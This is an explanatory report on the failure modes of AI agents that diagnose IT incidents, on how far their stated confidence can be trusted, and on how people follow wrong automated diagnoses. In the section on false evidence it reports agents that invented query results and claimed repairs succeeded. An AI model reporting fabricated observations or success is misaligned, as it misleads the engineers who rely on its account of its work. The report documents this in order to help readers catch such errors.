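In the cache case, the misleading line was at least on a chart that an engineer had chosen. An agent that searches telemetry on its own can be misled by whatever stands out most. Grafana Labs' *Knowledge Graph as context for LLMs* (2026) describes an incident in the company's own log-search service, which relies on an index. One tenant (a customer account on the shared system) began putting whole blocks of structured data into an indexed field. Every distinct value in that field gets its own entry, and two such blocks are almost never identical, so the number of distinct values rose from about 2,700 a day to more than 86,000.

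The index no longer fitted in memory. The servers that held it reached their 8 GB limit, crashed, restarted and filled up again roughly every 48 minutes. Lookups slowed, search programs queued behind them, and users noticed slow searches. The alert fired on those slow searches, three steps away from the cause. The oversized index had also made the tenant's own searches slow and resource-intensive, and this surge of heavy queries was the most conspicuous thing in the telemetry.

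Grafana Labs replayed the incident with Claude Opus 4.8. In 16 runs the agent had only raw telemetry, and in another 16 it could also use the company's Knowledge Graph, a map of a system's components and their dependencies. In ten of the runs without the map, the agent blamed the query storm and concluded that the system was recovering on its own. It found the true cause in one of the 16 runs without the map and in 15 of the 16 with it. The correct fix was to stop indexing the field.

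Grafana sells the Knowledge Graph, and it chose this incident because it expected the product to do well on it. The map also includes health assessments and recent changes, so the experiment does not show that the dependencies alone produced the result. In a second incident, where the decisive evidence was a single log line that the map did not contain, the agent was right in eight of 16 runs with the map and seven of 16 without it.

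Ten of the agent's 16 runs were wrong, and a recipient who took the most common answer would have wrongly blamed the queries. Disagreement between runs is more informative than the most common answer. In one week of production use at Grafana Labs, two agents, one with the map and one without, both investigated 553 alerts. They reached different conclusions on 30% of them, and in those cases at least one of the two diagnoses was usually wrong or incomplete.

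A non-expert can notice the gap in a diagnosis of this kind. It attributes slow searches to heavy queries but does not explain why the queries became heavy that day. A recipient can ask what caused the named cause. For a true root cause, the answer is normally an identifiable change or defect, such as the tenant's decision to index a new kind of data.

A diagnosis can also mistake an effect for the cause when a measurement includes more than its name suggests. *The hard part of AI root cause analysis* (Sivko, 2026) tested eleven models on a network delay between a shop's catalogue service and its database. The database times each query from the first byte it receives to the last byte it sends back, so time spent on the network counts as query time and a healthy database appears to have slowed down. Ten models identified the real cause, an experiment that was deliberately delaying network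 traffic in the cluster. Qwen3 Coder Next, a model small enough for a company to run itself, blamed the database and advised scaling it up. But the database's processor use looked normal, and the travel time for messages between the two machines had risen in step with the query times.

Sivko gave every model a short, prepared summary that contained the answer, and concluded that finding the right data is now harder for these tools than reasoning about it. The test covered only one incident, and Sivko's company, Coroot, sells software that prepares such summaries. Still, the result agrees with the Grafana replays, in which a strong model usually failed when it had to find the evidence itself.

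### Blaming the component that reports the problem

A component that depends on a broken one often looks more abnormal than the broken one does. Many diagnostic methods rank components by how far their measurements depart from normal. *Graph-Free Root Cause Analysis* (2026) explains how this ranking can be reversed. Suppose a fault adds a delay that is short in absolute terms but large compared with the usual variation in response times. The service that calls the faulty one may then have more abnormal response times than the faulty service, and the method ranks the caller first.

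Language models make a similar mistake with text. In one example from researchers at the University of Waterloo, a web service logs an error "in a downstream service", and the model names the web service as the root cause. Wang and colleagues found agents that attributed faults in a gateway, which directs incoming traffic, to the business services behind it. The recipient may be able to spot this mistake in the diagnosis itself. If the quoted log line comes from the suspected component but refers to a problem in a different one, somebody needs to check the other component's records.

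Traces, the records of requests moving between services, can make it harder for a model to diagnose a fault correctly. The Waterloo researchers removed one kind of telemetry at a time and found that their models often did better without traces. With traces, the models concentrated on which service called which and overlooked other connections, such as which machine a service was running on. A diagnosis that follows a chain of calls between services may therefore have missed a fault in a machine that several of them share.

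### Settling on an answer too early

Agents also go wrong in how they search. Wang and colleagues read a varied selection of failed investigations from all eleven of their models, so their findings show what kinds of failure occur but not how often. Some agents stopped at the first plausible explanation, like those in SREGym. Others confirmed that the network connection was working but did not go on to check routing or configuration. A failed component may write no logs at all, and some agents treated the missing logs as a lack of evidence when they were a clue.

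Palcuie has seen the same haste at Anthropic. Given the time window of an incident, Claude quickly finds the software changes made in that window and then tends to announce the root cause. Palcuie thinks it has usually found something like three possibilities that still need investigation.

*Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, the Waterloo study by Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026), links such habits to wrong answers. In 48,000 simulated investigations, six open models tried to diagnose 300 faults planted in two demonstration systems. The models received a list of alerts and either a full description of the system or tools for exploring it. They had to propose three causes, ranked by likelihood, and give a location, fault type, path to the symptoms and justification for each.

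The researchers read 170 of the results to draw up a list of 16 reasoning failures. GPT-5 then looked for these failures in 3,073 investigations, and two of the researchers checked a sample of 30 and found its labels reliable. Four failures were the clearest predictors of a wrong answer:

- Anchoring: the model commits to one explanation early and neglects the alternatives.
- Stalling: it repeats the same plans or reasoning without making progress.
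- Arbitrary choice of evidence: it investigates one copy of a login service, for example, although another copy had the same alerts earlier.
- Failure to update: it suspects a data store of discarding entries, a later query shows that the store is healthy, and the final answer still blames it.

When any one of these was present, the share of correct answers was at least 15 percentage points lower, and a correct answer was at least 45% less likely. These figures are also correlations. A difficult incident could easily cause both a stalled investigation and a wrong answer, so preventing the stall would not necessarily prevent the wrong answer.

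The models were small or old, with 3 billion to 104 billion parameters. Even the best had the right location and fault type among its three proposals in at most 36% of cases on the smaller system and 9% on the larger one. Each investigation contained about five failures on average. Today's models do much better on comparable tests, so these rates are a poor guide to current products. The kinds of failure are more relevant, since Wang and colleagues saw several of them in newer models.

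Stalling and failure to update appear mainly in the record of the investigation, which many recipients never open. A finished diagnosis can be short and orderly even if the search behind it went in circles. Anchoring is easier to detect from the final text because the alternatives are missing. Riddell and colleagues told GPT-5 to mark an investigation as anchored if the investigating model listed fewer than two reasonable alternatives and went straight to a definite cause. A recipient can apply nearly the same rule, although some products leave out alternatives that the agent considered.

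Two other failures, blaming the reporting component and relying on weak evidence, seemed to be associated with *correct* answers. Riddell and colleagues attribute this to models being required to give three proposals. A model that was confident in its first often had to add less plausible ones, and the bad reasoning appeared there. Weak reasoning in the third entry of a ranked list is therefore poor evidence that the first is wrong.

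An agent that stops early can also miss half of a comparison. In one case from Wang and colleagues, an agent correctly reported that a login service was using the wrong port, or connection number, for its database. The agent had tried port 34001 and failed to connect, but it never looked up the database's actual port, 3306. A stopped database or a blocked network could also have caused the failure. In another case, response times had risen from about 2 milliseconds to 4 seconds, and the agent correctly blamed a delay in the program's code. It had never opened the code, which contained a deliberate three-second pause.

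Both diagnoses were right, but a recipient would still have had good reason to question them. A diagnosis of a mismatch should include both values, and a diagnosis of faulty code should identify the lines.

### Evidence that is false or missing

Grafana's engineers once accidentally started an agent without any query tools, so it had no access to data. The agent said it would query metrics and logs, wrote out the queries, invented successful results, and produced a confident, well-organised root-cause analysis of a rise in refused logins. This was one run on an older model, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens, but it shows that a detailed diagnosis with queries and numbers can contain no real observations.

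Riddell and colleagues distinguish two forms of this failure. In one, the model cites an alert or measurement that does not exist. In the other, it states that it cannot call a tool, assumes what the tool would have returned, and later treats the assumption as fact. The second form may leave phrases such as "I will assume" in the record, but the wording does not reveal the first, because an invented number looks the same as a real one. The recipient has to trace each number to its source, and if even one source is missing, that is reason enough to distrust the rest.

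Agents can also invent the outcome of a repair. Hugging Face's *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* describes an analysis of 310 incident investigations by an agent that ran on three different models. One of the failure types it lists is incorrect verification, which it describes as "hallucinating success". A statement about the cause needs a measurement from before the repair, so a statement that the service has recovered needs a separate one taken afterwards.

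Evidence can also be genuine but irrelevant. Wang and colleagues describe agents that tested a connection with the wrong port number. The connection failed, as it would have on a healthy system, but the agent could present this failure as a symptom of the outage. A recipient who repeated the test would get the same error and might feel reassured. Running the test against a healthy copy of the service would reveal the mistake in the test, since it would fail there too.

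Sometimes the data does not contain the evidence needed to identify the cause. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* separates these cases from errors of reasoning by giving a second agent the correct answer and having it try to reconstruct a path to that answer from the records. The original mistake counts as a reasoning gap if the records contained the needed signal, and as data ambiguity if no available source did. The method probably undercounts ambiguous cases, because an agent that already knows the answer can argue for it from evidence that would not have singled it out.

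People who read a diagnosis, too, will find that much of the telemetry seems to support a cause once they have it in mind. A recipient can usefully ask whether the agent had access to the kind of record that would reveal the fault. A diagnosis that rules out a network fault is of little use if the agent had no network measurements, and a list of the sources it searched would show this.

### Caution that disappears when someone asks for advice

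Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, found that four models from 2026 can distinguish correlation from causation very well but mostly fail to do so when somebody asks them for advice. The models were Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from Anthropic, GPT 5.5 from OpenAI and Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google. The mistakes in the cache case and the Grafana replays therefore do not necessarily show that the models involved failed to understand the distinction.

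Okumura wrote six business scenarios, each with a correlation that did not justify a causal conclusion. In one, firms that had adopted AI agents held fewer meetings, but they might have adopted the agents in order to hold fewer meetings. Each model saw every scenario in two versions. One asked it to examine the causal relationships in the data academically, and the other asked what management should do and how to explain this at a meeting. An answer counted as cautious if it named a specific problem, such as another factor that could have caused both changes.

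Of the 240 answers to each version, 235 were cautious in the academic version and 35 in the advisory version. Individual models were cautious in 91.7% to 100% of their academic answers and 6.7% to 18.3% of their advisory ones. All but one of the 35 cautious advisory answers came from a single scenario, which asked how the company should *judge* the matter. The other five scenarios asked for a recommendation or for help in justifying one, and only one of those 200 answers was cautious.

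Okumura then added one sentence after the first answer: "Please reconsider this judgment from the perspective of causal relationships." Depending on the model, between 71.4% and 100% of the incautious answers became cautious. The sentence mentioned no particular flaw, so the models must have been able to find the flaws without help.

The experiment has limits. The academic version told the models to think about causes, so part of the gap comes from that instruction rather than the request for advice. Claude Opus 4.7 graded all the answers, including its own, although Okumura checked 50 of them by hand and agreed with 90% of those grades. The scenarios concerned business decisions, and the models could not gather more data, as an agent can during an outage.

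The request for advice is still close to what an on-call engineer would type during an incident. Asked "What should we do about this?", a model may give a recommendation without the objections it could have listed. In that case the caveats are missing because of how the question was asked, and asking the tool to reconsider takes only a few seconds. The second answer also needs some judgement, because caution was always correct in Okumura's scenarios. The experiment did not test whether asking a model to reconsider would also make it back away from a cause it had properly established.

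An answer can also include an objection in its body but leave it out of its conclusion. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) describes an automatic judge that rejects an answer if its reasoning treats a causal claim as invalid but its final verdict accepts the claim. An answer that is wrong throughout will still pass, because its reasoning and verdict agree. A recipient can do the same check by comparing the conclusion with the paragraphs above it, but the same limit applies.

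### Signs to look for

Signs of bad reasoning are more useful for deciding which diagnoses to check first and what to ask than for proving a diagnosis wrong. Many of the correct diagnoses in Cloud-OpsBench had incomplete evidence, and a careful reader would have questioned them. Many of the signs below come from the instructions that Riddell and colleagues wrote for GPT-5. Their study did not test whether people who look for these signs catch more errors.

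| Failure | Visible sign | Quick check |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation taken for cause | The main evidence is two lines that rise together | Ask what else could raise both, and find a measurement on which the explanations differ |
| Conspicuous effect blamed | The text names heavy load or slow queries but not why they began | Ask what caused the named cause |
| Reporting component blamed | The quoted log line complains about a different component | Look at that other component's records |
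| Measurement misread | The direction makes no sense, such as "memory use is down, indicating a memory leak" | Look up what the metric counts and where its timing starts and stops |
| Cause later than effect | The supposed cause has a later time than the first symptom, or no time at all | Put the events in order of time |
| No route from cause to effect | The text says that A broke B without a connection between them | Ask how A reaches B, and find that link on a system diagram |
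| Location too precise | The text blames one copy of a service when all copies have the same alerts | Compare the blamed copy with another one |
| Arbitrary choice of evidence | The argument rests on a late or isolated alert | Sort the alerts by time and ask about the earliest |
| Anchoring | The text offers one explanation and no rejected alternatives | Ask for the next most likely cause and the evidence against it |
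| Half a comparison | The text reports a mismatch but gives only one value | Ask for the other value |
| Failure to update | A later result in the record contradicts the conclusion | Search the record for the blamed component and read the last result |
| Stalling | The record repeats the same plans or queries | See whether the second half contains any new facts |
| Invented evidence | Numbers have no source, or the record contains "I will assume" | Open or rerun one of the queries |
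| Symptom restated as cause | The text repeats the complaint and adds a vague list of suspects | Cross out everything that was already in the alert and read what remains |
| Suppressed caution | A firm recommendation comes with no other possible explanation | Ask the tool to reconsider the causal claim |

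## Deciding how much stated confidence is worth

Looking for flaws in a diagnosis takes time, so a recipient may prefer to rely on a sign of the tool's confidence. Some products attach a percentage to each diagnosis, or a label such as "high confidence". Without these, people judge confidence by the tone and length of the text, or run the tool again to see whether the answer changes. Any of these signals helps only if wrong diagnoses tend to score lower on it than right ones, and an organisation can measure whether they do.

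### Measuring calibration

A tool is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of the diagnoses it gives with 80% confidence, 80% are right. To measure calibration, an organisation takes past diagnoses of incidents whose true causes it has confirmed, sorts them into bands by stated confidence, and calculates the share that were right in each band, called the hit rate. The table shows the hit rates for an invented tool that was right in 70 of 100 cases.

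| Stated confidence | Diagnoses | Average stated | Right | Hit rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95–100% | 40 | 98% | 38 | 95% | 3 points |
| 90–94% | 20 | 92% | 16 | 80% | 12 points |
| 80–89% | 20 | 85% | 10 | 50% | 35 points |
| Below 80% | 20 | 70% | 6 | 30% | 40 points |

Researchers usually summarise such a table with the expected calibration error, the average gap weighted by the number of diagnoses in each band. Here it is 0.4 × 3 + 0.2 × 12 + 0.2 × 35 + 0.2 × 40 = 18.6 points, or 0.186. A perfectly calibrated tool would score zero.

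The invented tool is overconfident, but its numbers are still useful because the hit rate falls with each lower confidence band. This ability to score right answers above wrong ones is called discrimination. A common measure of it is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The invented tool gets 0.83, counting ties within a band as half.

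A tool can have either property without the other. If it attached "70%" to all 100 diagnoses, its calibration error would be zero, but the number wouldn't help anyone decide which diagnoses to check. Poor calibration is also easier to repair. Once an organisation has the table, it can read "85%" as "about 50%". No such correction works for a tool that gives right and wrong diagnoses the same scores.

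The bands need plenty of cases. With 10 right out of 20, the true hit rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 28% and 72%.

### Tone and length

Most readers have no table and judge by the writing. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well this works with 301 people in the United States. Participants read a question and a model's explanation of its answer, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. The questions were either multiple-choice questions on academic subjects or short trivia, and the models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o.

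The researchers could also read the probability that each model internally assigned to its answer, which the participants did not see. That probability separated right from wrong answers fairly well, with an AUC between 0.75 and 0.78. The participants' estimates had an AUC of only 0.59 to 0.60 and were mostly too high on the multiple-choice questions.

In a second experiment, the researchers had the models write explanations that sounded unsure, somewhat sure or sure, regardless of the models' internal probability. Readers were more confident when the explanation sounded surer. They also trusted long explanations, with medians of 64 to 115 words, more than short ones of 24 to 34 words, but the extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the model gave only its answer and a statement of how sure it was.

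An AI's tone can be informative if someone makes it match the model's internal probability. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the ratings in which the two happened to match, and both calibration and discrimination improved. The readers' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, however. Readers could now recognise a doubtful answer but did not know enough to replace it. A recipient in that position can still use the doubt to decide when to call an expert.

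The participants were not engineers, and the models are old. But a long, confident diagnosis gives its recipient the same cues the participants had. A hedge in the original diagnosis may also be missing from the summary a manager reads.

### Percentages that agents give themselves

A stated percentage looks more precise than a tone. The best evidence on how agents arrive at such percentages comes from programming tasks. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave agents 100 difficult tasks in existing software projects. A second agent, running on the same model, then reviewed each result and estimated the probability that it was correct.

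| Model | Average estimate | Actually correct | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

These models are about a year old, and newer ones succeed more often, which alone would narrow the gap between the first two columns. The last column is more worrying, because the estimates barely separated good work from bad. Agents that saw only the unattempted task did slightly better on average than agents that reviewed the result. The samples were too small to establish this difference, but Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution reassures the reviewer. A well-written diagnosis could easily reassure its reader in the same way.

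Telling the reviewer to look for bugs before giving a number reduced the overconfidence. In one case, a standard reviewer gave a one-line change that later failed an 85% chance of working, because it resembled other code in the project. The bug-hunting reviewer gave it 25%, after finding that a later step would drop the new information. With GPT-5.2-Codex, however, the instruction lowered the estimates for good and bad work about equally. A simple statistical correction to the original estimates would have reduced the calibration error to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for bug-hunting, but neither would have made the model better at spotting failures. With the other two models, estimates fell more for bad work, though again the samples were small. So asking a diagnostic tool what is wrong with its diagnosis before asking for a percentage is worth trying, mostly for the objections it may produce.

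*The Confidence Dichotomy*, a 2026 paper on agents that use tools, found that evidence-gathering tools such as web search systematically make agents overconfident because they return noisy information. Telemetry is noisy too, and diagnostic agents spend most of their runs gathering it.

*ARGUS* (Senja, Razavi Zadegan and Leitner, 2026) describes a diagnostic assistant for Kubernetes incidents that runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a prototype, the model rated its own confidence. The ratings were poorly calibrated and changed between runs of the same scenario, so the developers replaced them.

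Training may make stated confidence more reliable. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded an agent for confidence that matched the eventual outcome of its task, and even a weak agent's confidence became a reliable early signal of that outcome. A vendor that has trained its tool in a similar way should be able to produce a table showing how often diagnoses in each confidence band were correct for incidents like the buyer's.

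### Agreement between repeated runs

Agreement across repeated runs can be a poor reason to trust a tool's diagnosis. In tests by Su and colleagues, the pipeline that found the misbehaving webhook diagnosed each of 21 faults five times, and GPT-6 Astra graded the 105 diagnoses. The pipeline was right all five times on 16 faults and wrong all five times on the other five. If each attempt had independently had the same 76% chance of success, only about five of the 21 faults would have had five right diagnoses.

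Repeating the diagnosis did not expose any of the pipeline's five errors. This pipeline is an extreme case because its model only picks from a list, which leaves little room for variation. But GPT-6 Astra's results on Edge Delta's incidents had the same pattern over three attempts.

Answers vary more when models write free text, so agreement between them gives some indication of whether they are right. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 members of a graduate course had collected from three versions of GPT-4.1, with 50 answers to each question per run. More consistent answers were more often right in all twelve comparisons, but the link was weak. On hard science questions with four options, the full-size model gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong. A smaller version was less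 consistent but about equally accurate. High agreement can therefore reflect the model's general tendency to repeat answers and have little to do with the question.

Ding also shuffled the four options on 48 questions. The content of the full-size model's most common answer stayed the same in only 56% of cases, so some of its consistency had come from the position of the options. Rerunning a diagnosis with the evidence in a different order, or from a different alert, might reveal more than repeating it exactly, though Ding did not test this on diagnoses. An unchanged answer is weak support for a diagnosis, and no support when it comes from a tool like the pipeline.

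### Agreement between different models

Different models often make the same mistakes, so a second model from another company is a less independent check than it seems. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models have more similar errors, so better models will not necessarily be better checks on one another.

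Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, set out the arithmetic. If two models have error rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share of cases in which both are wrong is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from shared weaknesses. Suppose two diagnostic tools are each wrong in 30 of 100 incidents. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 9. With a correlation of 0.3, which is typical of what Gorbett and colleagues measured, both are wrong in about 15 and both are right in about 55. If they name the same wrong cause in 10 of the 15 incidents where both are wrong, they agree on 65 diagnoses, and 55 of those are right.

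In this example, agreement raises the chance that a diagnosis is right from 70% to 85%. Checking the 35 disagreements would catch 20 of the first tool's 30 errors, while rerunning a tool that never changes its answer would catch none. The other ten errors would pass because both tools agree on them. The two-thirds figure is an assumption that roughly matches Ding's comparison of GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on questions that both got wrong. Open-ended diagnoses allow many more wrong answers than a four-option question, which should make accidental agreement rarer, but a conspicuous symptom may lead both tools to the same wrong cause.

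Agreement between models is weaker evidence when the models are wrong more often. Gorbett and colleagues had pairs of open models judge true and false statements, and in the worst case 37% of the statements that both accepted were false. They also examined simple classifiers that read each model's internal activity. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between these classifiers' errors, but hardly changed how often both accepted the same false statement. Individual error rates mattered more, so a recipient who can choose a second tool should give more weight to its accuracy than to whether it uses a different model family.

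How much agreement between models is worth also depends on what they are asked. Kaddour and colleagues asked three models to predict, before starting, whether they would succeed. All three made the same prediction for 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. When the models looked for bugs in finished work, they agreed on 44% of tasks, and 38% of those agreements were correct.

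### A separate confidence estimator

Instead of asking the tool about itself, a separate program can score its diagnoses. An early version for cloud incidents came from Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *PACE-LM*. It needs only the incident description and the proposed cause, so it works with any diagnostic tool:

1. The program finds similar past incidents and their confirmed causes, about 15 on average.
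2. GPT-4 judges several times whether these incidents contain enough evidence to assess the new one.
3. GPT-4 then scores the proposed cause against them.
4. The program combines the two scores and converts them into confidence bands. It sets the limits of the bands on 2,000 other incidents, so that stated confidence matches the hit rate.

On 3,000 test incidents, the calibration error for causes proposed by GPT-4 was 0.082, compared with 0.261 without the second step and the fitted bands. The second step helped because GPT-4 tended to overrate wrong causes when the past incidents gave little relevant information. GPT-4 also judged which causes were right in these tests, but people checked the causes in the 80–100% band and found 86% of them clearly similar or very similar to the true ones. The method depends on a large archive, in this case over 98,000 incidents from one company, and a smaller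 organisation would have far fewer.

Newer confidence estimators examine how the agent reached its answer. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) describes one that reads the whole run. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) describes one that needs a single run and no training data. It breaks its estimate into parts that a person can inspect, and was substantially better calibrated than the agents' own stated confidence.

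ARGUS estimates confidence much more simply. A fixed rule assigns a label from "Very Low" to "Very High" based on the share of the agent's queries that succeeded and how many of three kinds of background material it found. Senja and colleagues tested the tool on ten planted faults. Their rule gives seven diagnoses a "Very High" label and three a "High" label. Graders judged eight diagnoses fully correct and two partly correct, and both of the partly correct ones are among the seven with a "Very High" label. Ten cases prove little, but the label measures how much evidence the agent obtained, and an agent can have plenty of evidence and still misread it.

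The label also does not account for queries that the agent had no means of making. In a real incident, ARGUS correctly reported that Kubernetes could not fetch a program's image. A clean-up policy in the company's AWS account had deleted the image. ARGUS had no access to AWS, so it never made a query there that could fail and lower the score, and its report did not show that anything was missing.

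Of six on-call engineers at the company who gave their views, two found the label useful, while three either ignored it under stress or considered it harmful. One worried that high confidence early in an incident would send the team in the wrong direction. Several suggested that gaps in the evidence should be able to lower the label, but nothing should raise it above what the evidence supports.

### Withholding doubtful diagnoses

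A system can also use a confidence score to decide whether to show the recipient a diagnosis. Withholding one because confidence is too low is called abstention. Meta's *Leveraging AI for efficient incident response* (2024) describes a system that abstains. When an investigation begins, conventional rules narrow thousands of recent code changes to a few hundred. A language model, Llama 2, then looks at up to 20 changes at a time and picks the five most suspicious from each group. It repeats this with the selected changes until only five remain.

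Meta tested the system on past investigations, using only the information available at the start of each. The true cause was among the system's final five suggestions in 42% of the investigations. In the other 58%, an engineer who checked all five would have found that none was the cause. Meta therefore tries to detect low-confidence answers and does not show them, "sacrificing reach in favor of precision". It does not say how many answers it withholds or how accurate the remaining ones are.

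The invented tool from the start of this section made 100 diagnoses, of which 70 were right. If the company applied such a policy and withheld the 40 least confident diagnoses (the two lower bands), recipients would see 60, of which 54 were right and 6 wrong. Accuracy would rise from 70% to 90%, but the company would have withheld 16 right diagnoses along with 24 wrong ones.

That result depends on a confidence score that separates right diagnoses from wrong ones well. The next table shows the results of withholding 40 of the same 100 diagnoses using scores that separate them less well. The two middle rows assume that the scores of right and wrong diagnoses each follow a bell curve.

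| Confidence score | Right, shown | Wrong, shown | Accuracy of those shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information (AUC 0.5) | 42 | 18 | 70% |
| As weak as GPT-5.2-Codex's reviews (0.58) | 44 | 16 | 73% |
| As good as GPT-4o's internal probabilities (0.78) | 51 | 9 | 85% |
| The invented tool (0.83) | 54 | 6 | 90% |

With the weak score, the company loses 26 right diagnoses and gains three points of accuracy. If a vendor offers a confidence threshold, the buyer can ask how many right and wrong diagnoses are shown at each of several settings.

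Where to set the threshold depends on how much time right diagnoses save and wrong ones waste. Engineers who used ARGUS estimated that it saved 20 to 30 minutes on faults in an unfamiliar messaging system and two to five minutes on routine Kubernetes faults. Of the 40 withheld diagnoses, 16 are right. If each of those saved 25 minutes, they would save 400 minutes in total, so showing all 40 would save time overall only if each of the 24 wrong ones wasted less than about 17 minutes. If each right diagnosis saved three minutes, that limit would fall to two minutes, and almost any wrong diagnosis wastes more than that. Volume also matters. Meta (2025) reports that DrP, its later platform for automated investigations, runs 50,000 analyses a day, so each percentage point of wrong results would mean 500 wrong results a day.

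## What people do with a wrong diagnosis they cannot check

Even with a good confidence threshold, some wrong diagnoses reach recipients. Nobody seems to have published a controlled experiment that gave on-call engineers false diagnoses and counted how many followed them. The closest evidence comes from interviews with six on-call engineers, a trial with security analysts, and laboratory experiments in which students looked after a simulated life-support plant. In those experiments, between 20% and 74% of rested participants acted on the first wrong diagnosis they received.

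### On-call engineers

Senja and colleagues interviewed six engineers about ARGUS, the researchers' Kubernetes assistant. The engineers trusted its diagnoses more than its recommended fixes. All six used the diagnosis to form their first hypothesis, and all six questioned the fixes. One said, "If it did not include recommended fixes, I would fully trust it".

The tool's record partly justifies this. Across ten planted faults, no diagnosis was completely wrong, while graders rejected two sets of fixes. But wrong fixes are also easier to notice than wrong diagnoses, which may contain no obvious error. One rejected fix told the engineer to look for a program image in Amazon's registry, although the image came from Docker Hub. Anyone who knows the two services can see the mismatch in the command.

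The interviews show which checks engineers drop when they have a diagnosis. After reading that an image was missing, one engineer skipped the usual look at Kubernetes and went straight to the AWS console. Another could decide without opening a laptop whether an alert outside working hours needed escalation. Both shortcuts save time when the diagnosis is right but remove a chance to notice when it is wrong. The reports the engineers commented on were mostly right, so the interviews do not show what they would do with a false one.

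### Security analysts who received false reasons

Security analysts also work through long queues of alerts that are mostly harmless. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) had 167 analysts each judge 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as possible phishing. One group worked alone, another saw the verdicts of Microsoft's triage agent and could read its reasons, and a third saw the emails in the agent's order but not its verdicts.

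The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono created some by reversing verdicts and attaching justifications that fitted the emails. A fake Microsoft 365 message, for example, carried the agent's reasons for its verdict on a genuine one. Every queue contained one dangerous email marked safe and one harmless email marked malicious. The table shows how often analysts judged the emails correctly.

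| Agent's verdict | Analysts who saw it | Analysts working alone |
|---|---|---|
| "Malicious", correct | 88% | 82% |
| "Malicious", wrong | 46% | 52% |
| "Safe", correct | 86% | 65% |
| "Safe", wrong | 54% | 83% |

Only the differences in the two "safe" rows are statistically significant. Analysts examined the agent's "malicious" verdicts for themselves but tended to accept its "safe" ones. This was partly reasonable, because Bono had told them that 80% of "malicious" verdicts and 95% of "safe" ones were correct. In operations, a "safe" verdict corresponds to a diagnosis that leads people to stop investigating, such as the Grafana agent's conclusion that the log service was recovering on its own.

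Seeing a "safe" verdict made analysts 21 percentage points more accurate when it was right and 29 percentage points less accurate when it was wrong. If both kinds of case matter equally, the verdict helps on balance when its chance p of being right satisfies 21p > 29(1 − p), or p > 58%. But Bono's scoring gave four points for catching a dangerous email and one for clearing a harmless one. With that weighting, the verdict must be right about 85% of the time to help. A verdict that is right 95% of the time meets both thresholds. A diagnostic tool that is right 74% of the time, like the one in the earlier example with 40 incidents a month, meets only the first, though analysts who knew it was that unreliable might follow it less.

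Microsoft sells this agent, and Bono concludes that analysts don't need to review the emails it calls safe, because they would mostly agree with it anyway. The same figures could equally support having analysts decide before they see the agent's verdict, because those who worked alone caught 83% of the dangerous emails the agent had supposedly called safe.

### Students in a simulated control room

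Researchers at the Berlin Institute of Technology studied a task closer to root-cause analysis. They used a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system, which regulates oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity. When a valve leaks or sticks, or a sensor fails, an alarm goes off and an automated aid names the fault. The operator then has to order a repair, and a wrong order leaves the fault in place. The aid is a conventional program, but it puts the operator in much the same position as an AI diagnosis would.

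The readings needed to check the aid stay hidden until the operator clicks on them, so the researchers could record which ones each person opened. Each reading appears for ten seconds. Two to four readings were enough to confirm or refute most diagnoses.

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, first taught 56 engineering students to diagnose the plant's faults by hand. They then gave 42 of them the aid, warned them that it was not perfect, and told them to check its diagnoses before ordering a repair. The aid made 18 correct diagnoses in a row and then a wrong one. Eighteen of the 42 (43%) ordered the wrong repair. Thirteen of the 14 students who worked without the aid diagnosed the same fault correctly.

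Most of those who followed the aid could therefore probably have found the right answer themselves. On the other faults, students with the aid had been faster and had diagnosed nearly all of them correctly, compared with about 91% for students without it. Some versions also listed the steps to take or carried them out after the student approved, but this made no significant difference to how many students followed the wrong diagnosis.

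An earlier experiment with the same plant, reported by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), found a much higher figure, with 17 of 23 students following the wrong diagnosis. The aid had already missed two faults in that session, giving the students reason to doubt it, but their doubts about its alarms apparently did not extend to its diagnoses. On earlier faults, the students who later caught the wrong diagnosis had opened an average of 89% of the relevant readings, compared with 49% for those who later followed it.

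In the 2012 experiment, 11 of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis did so even though they had opened every reading they needed to refute it. The students who caught the mistake spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, while those who missed it read at their usual pace.

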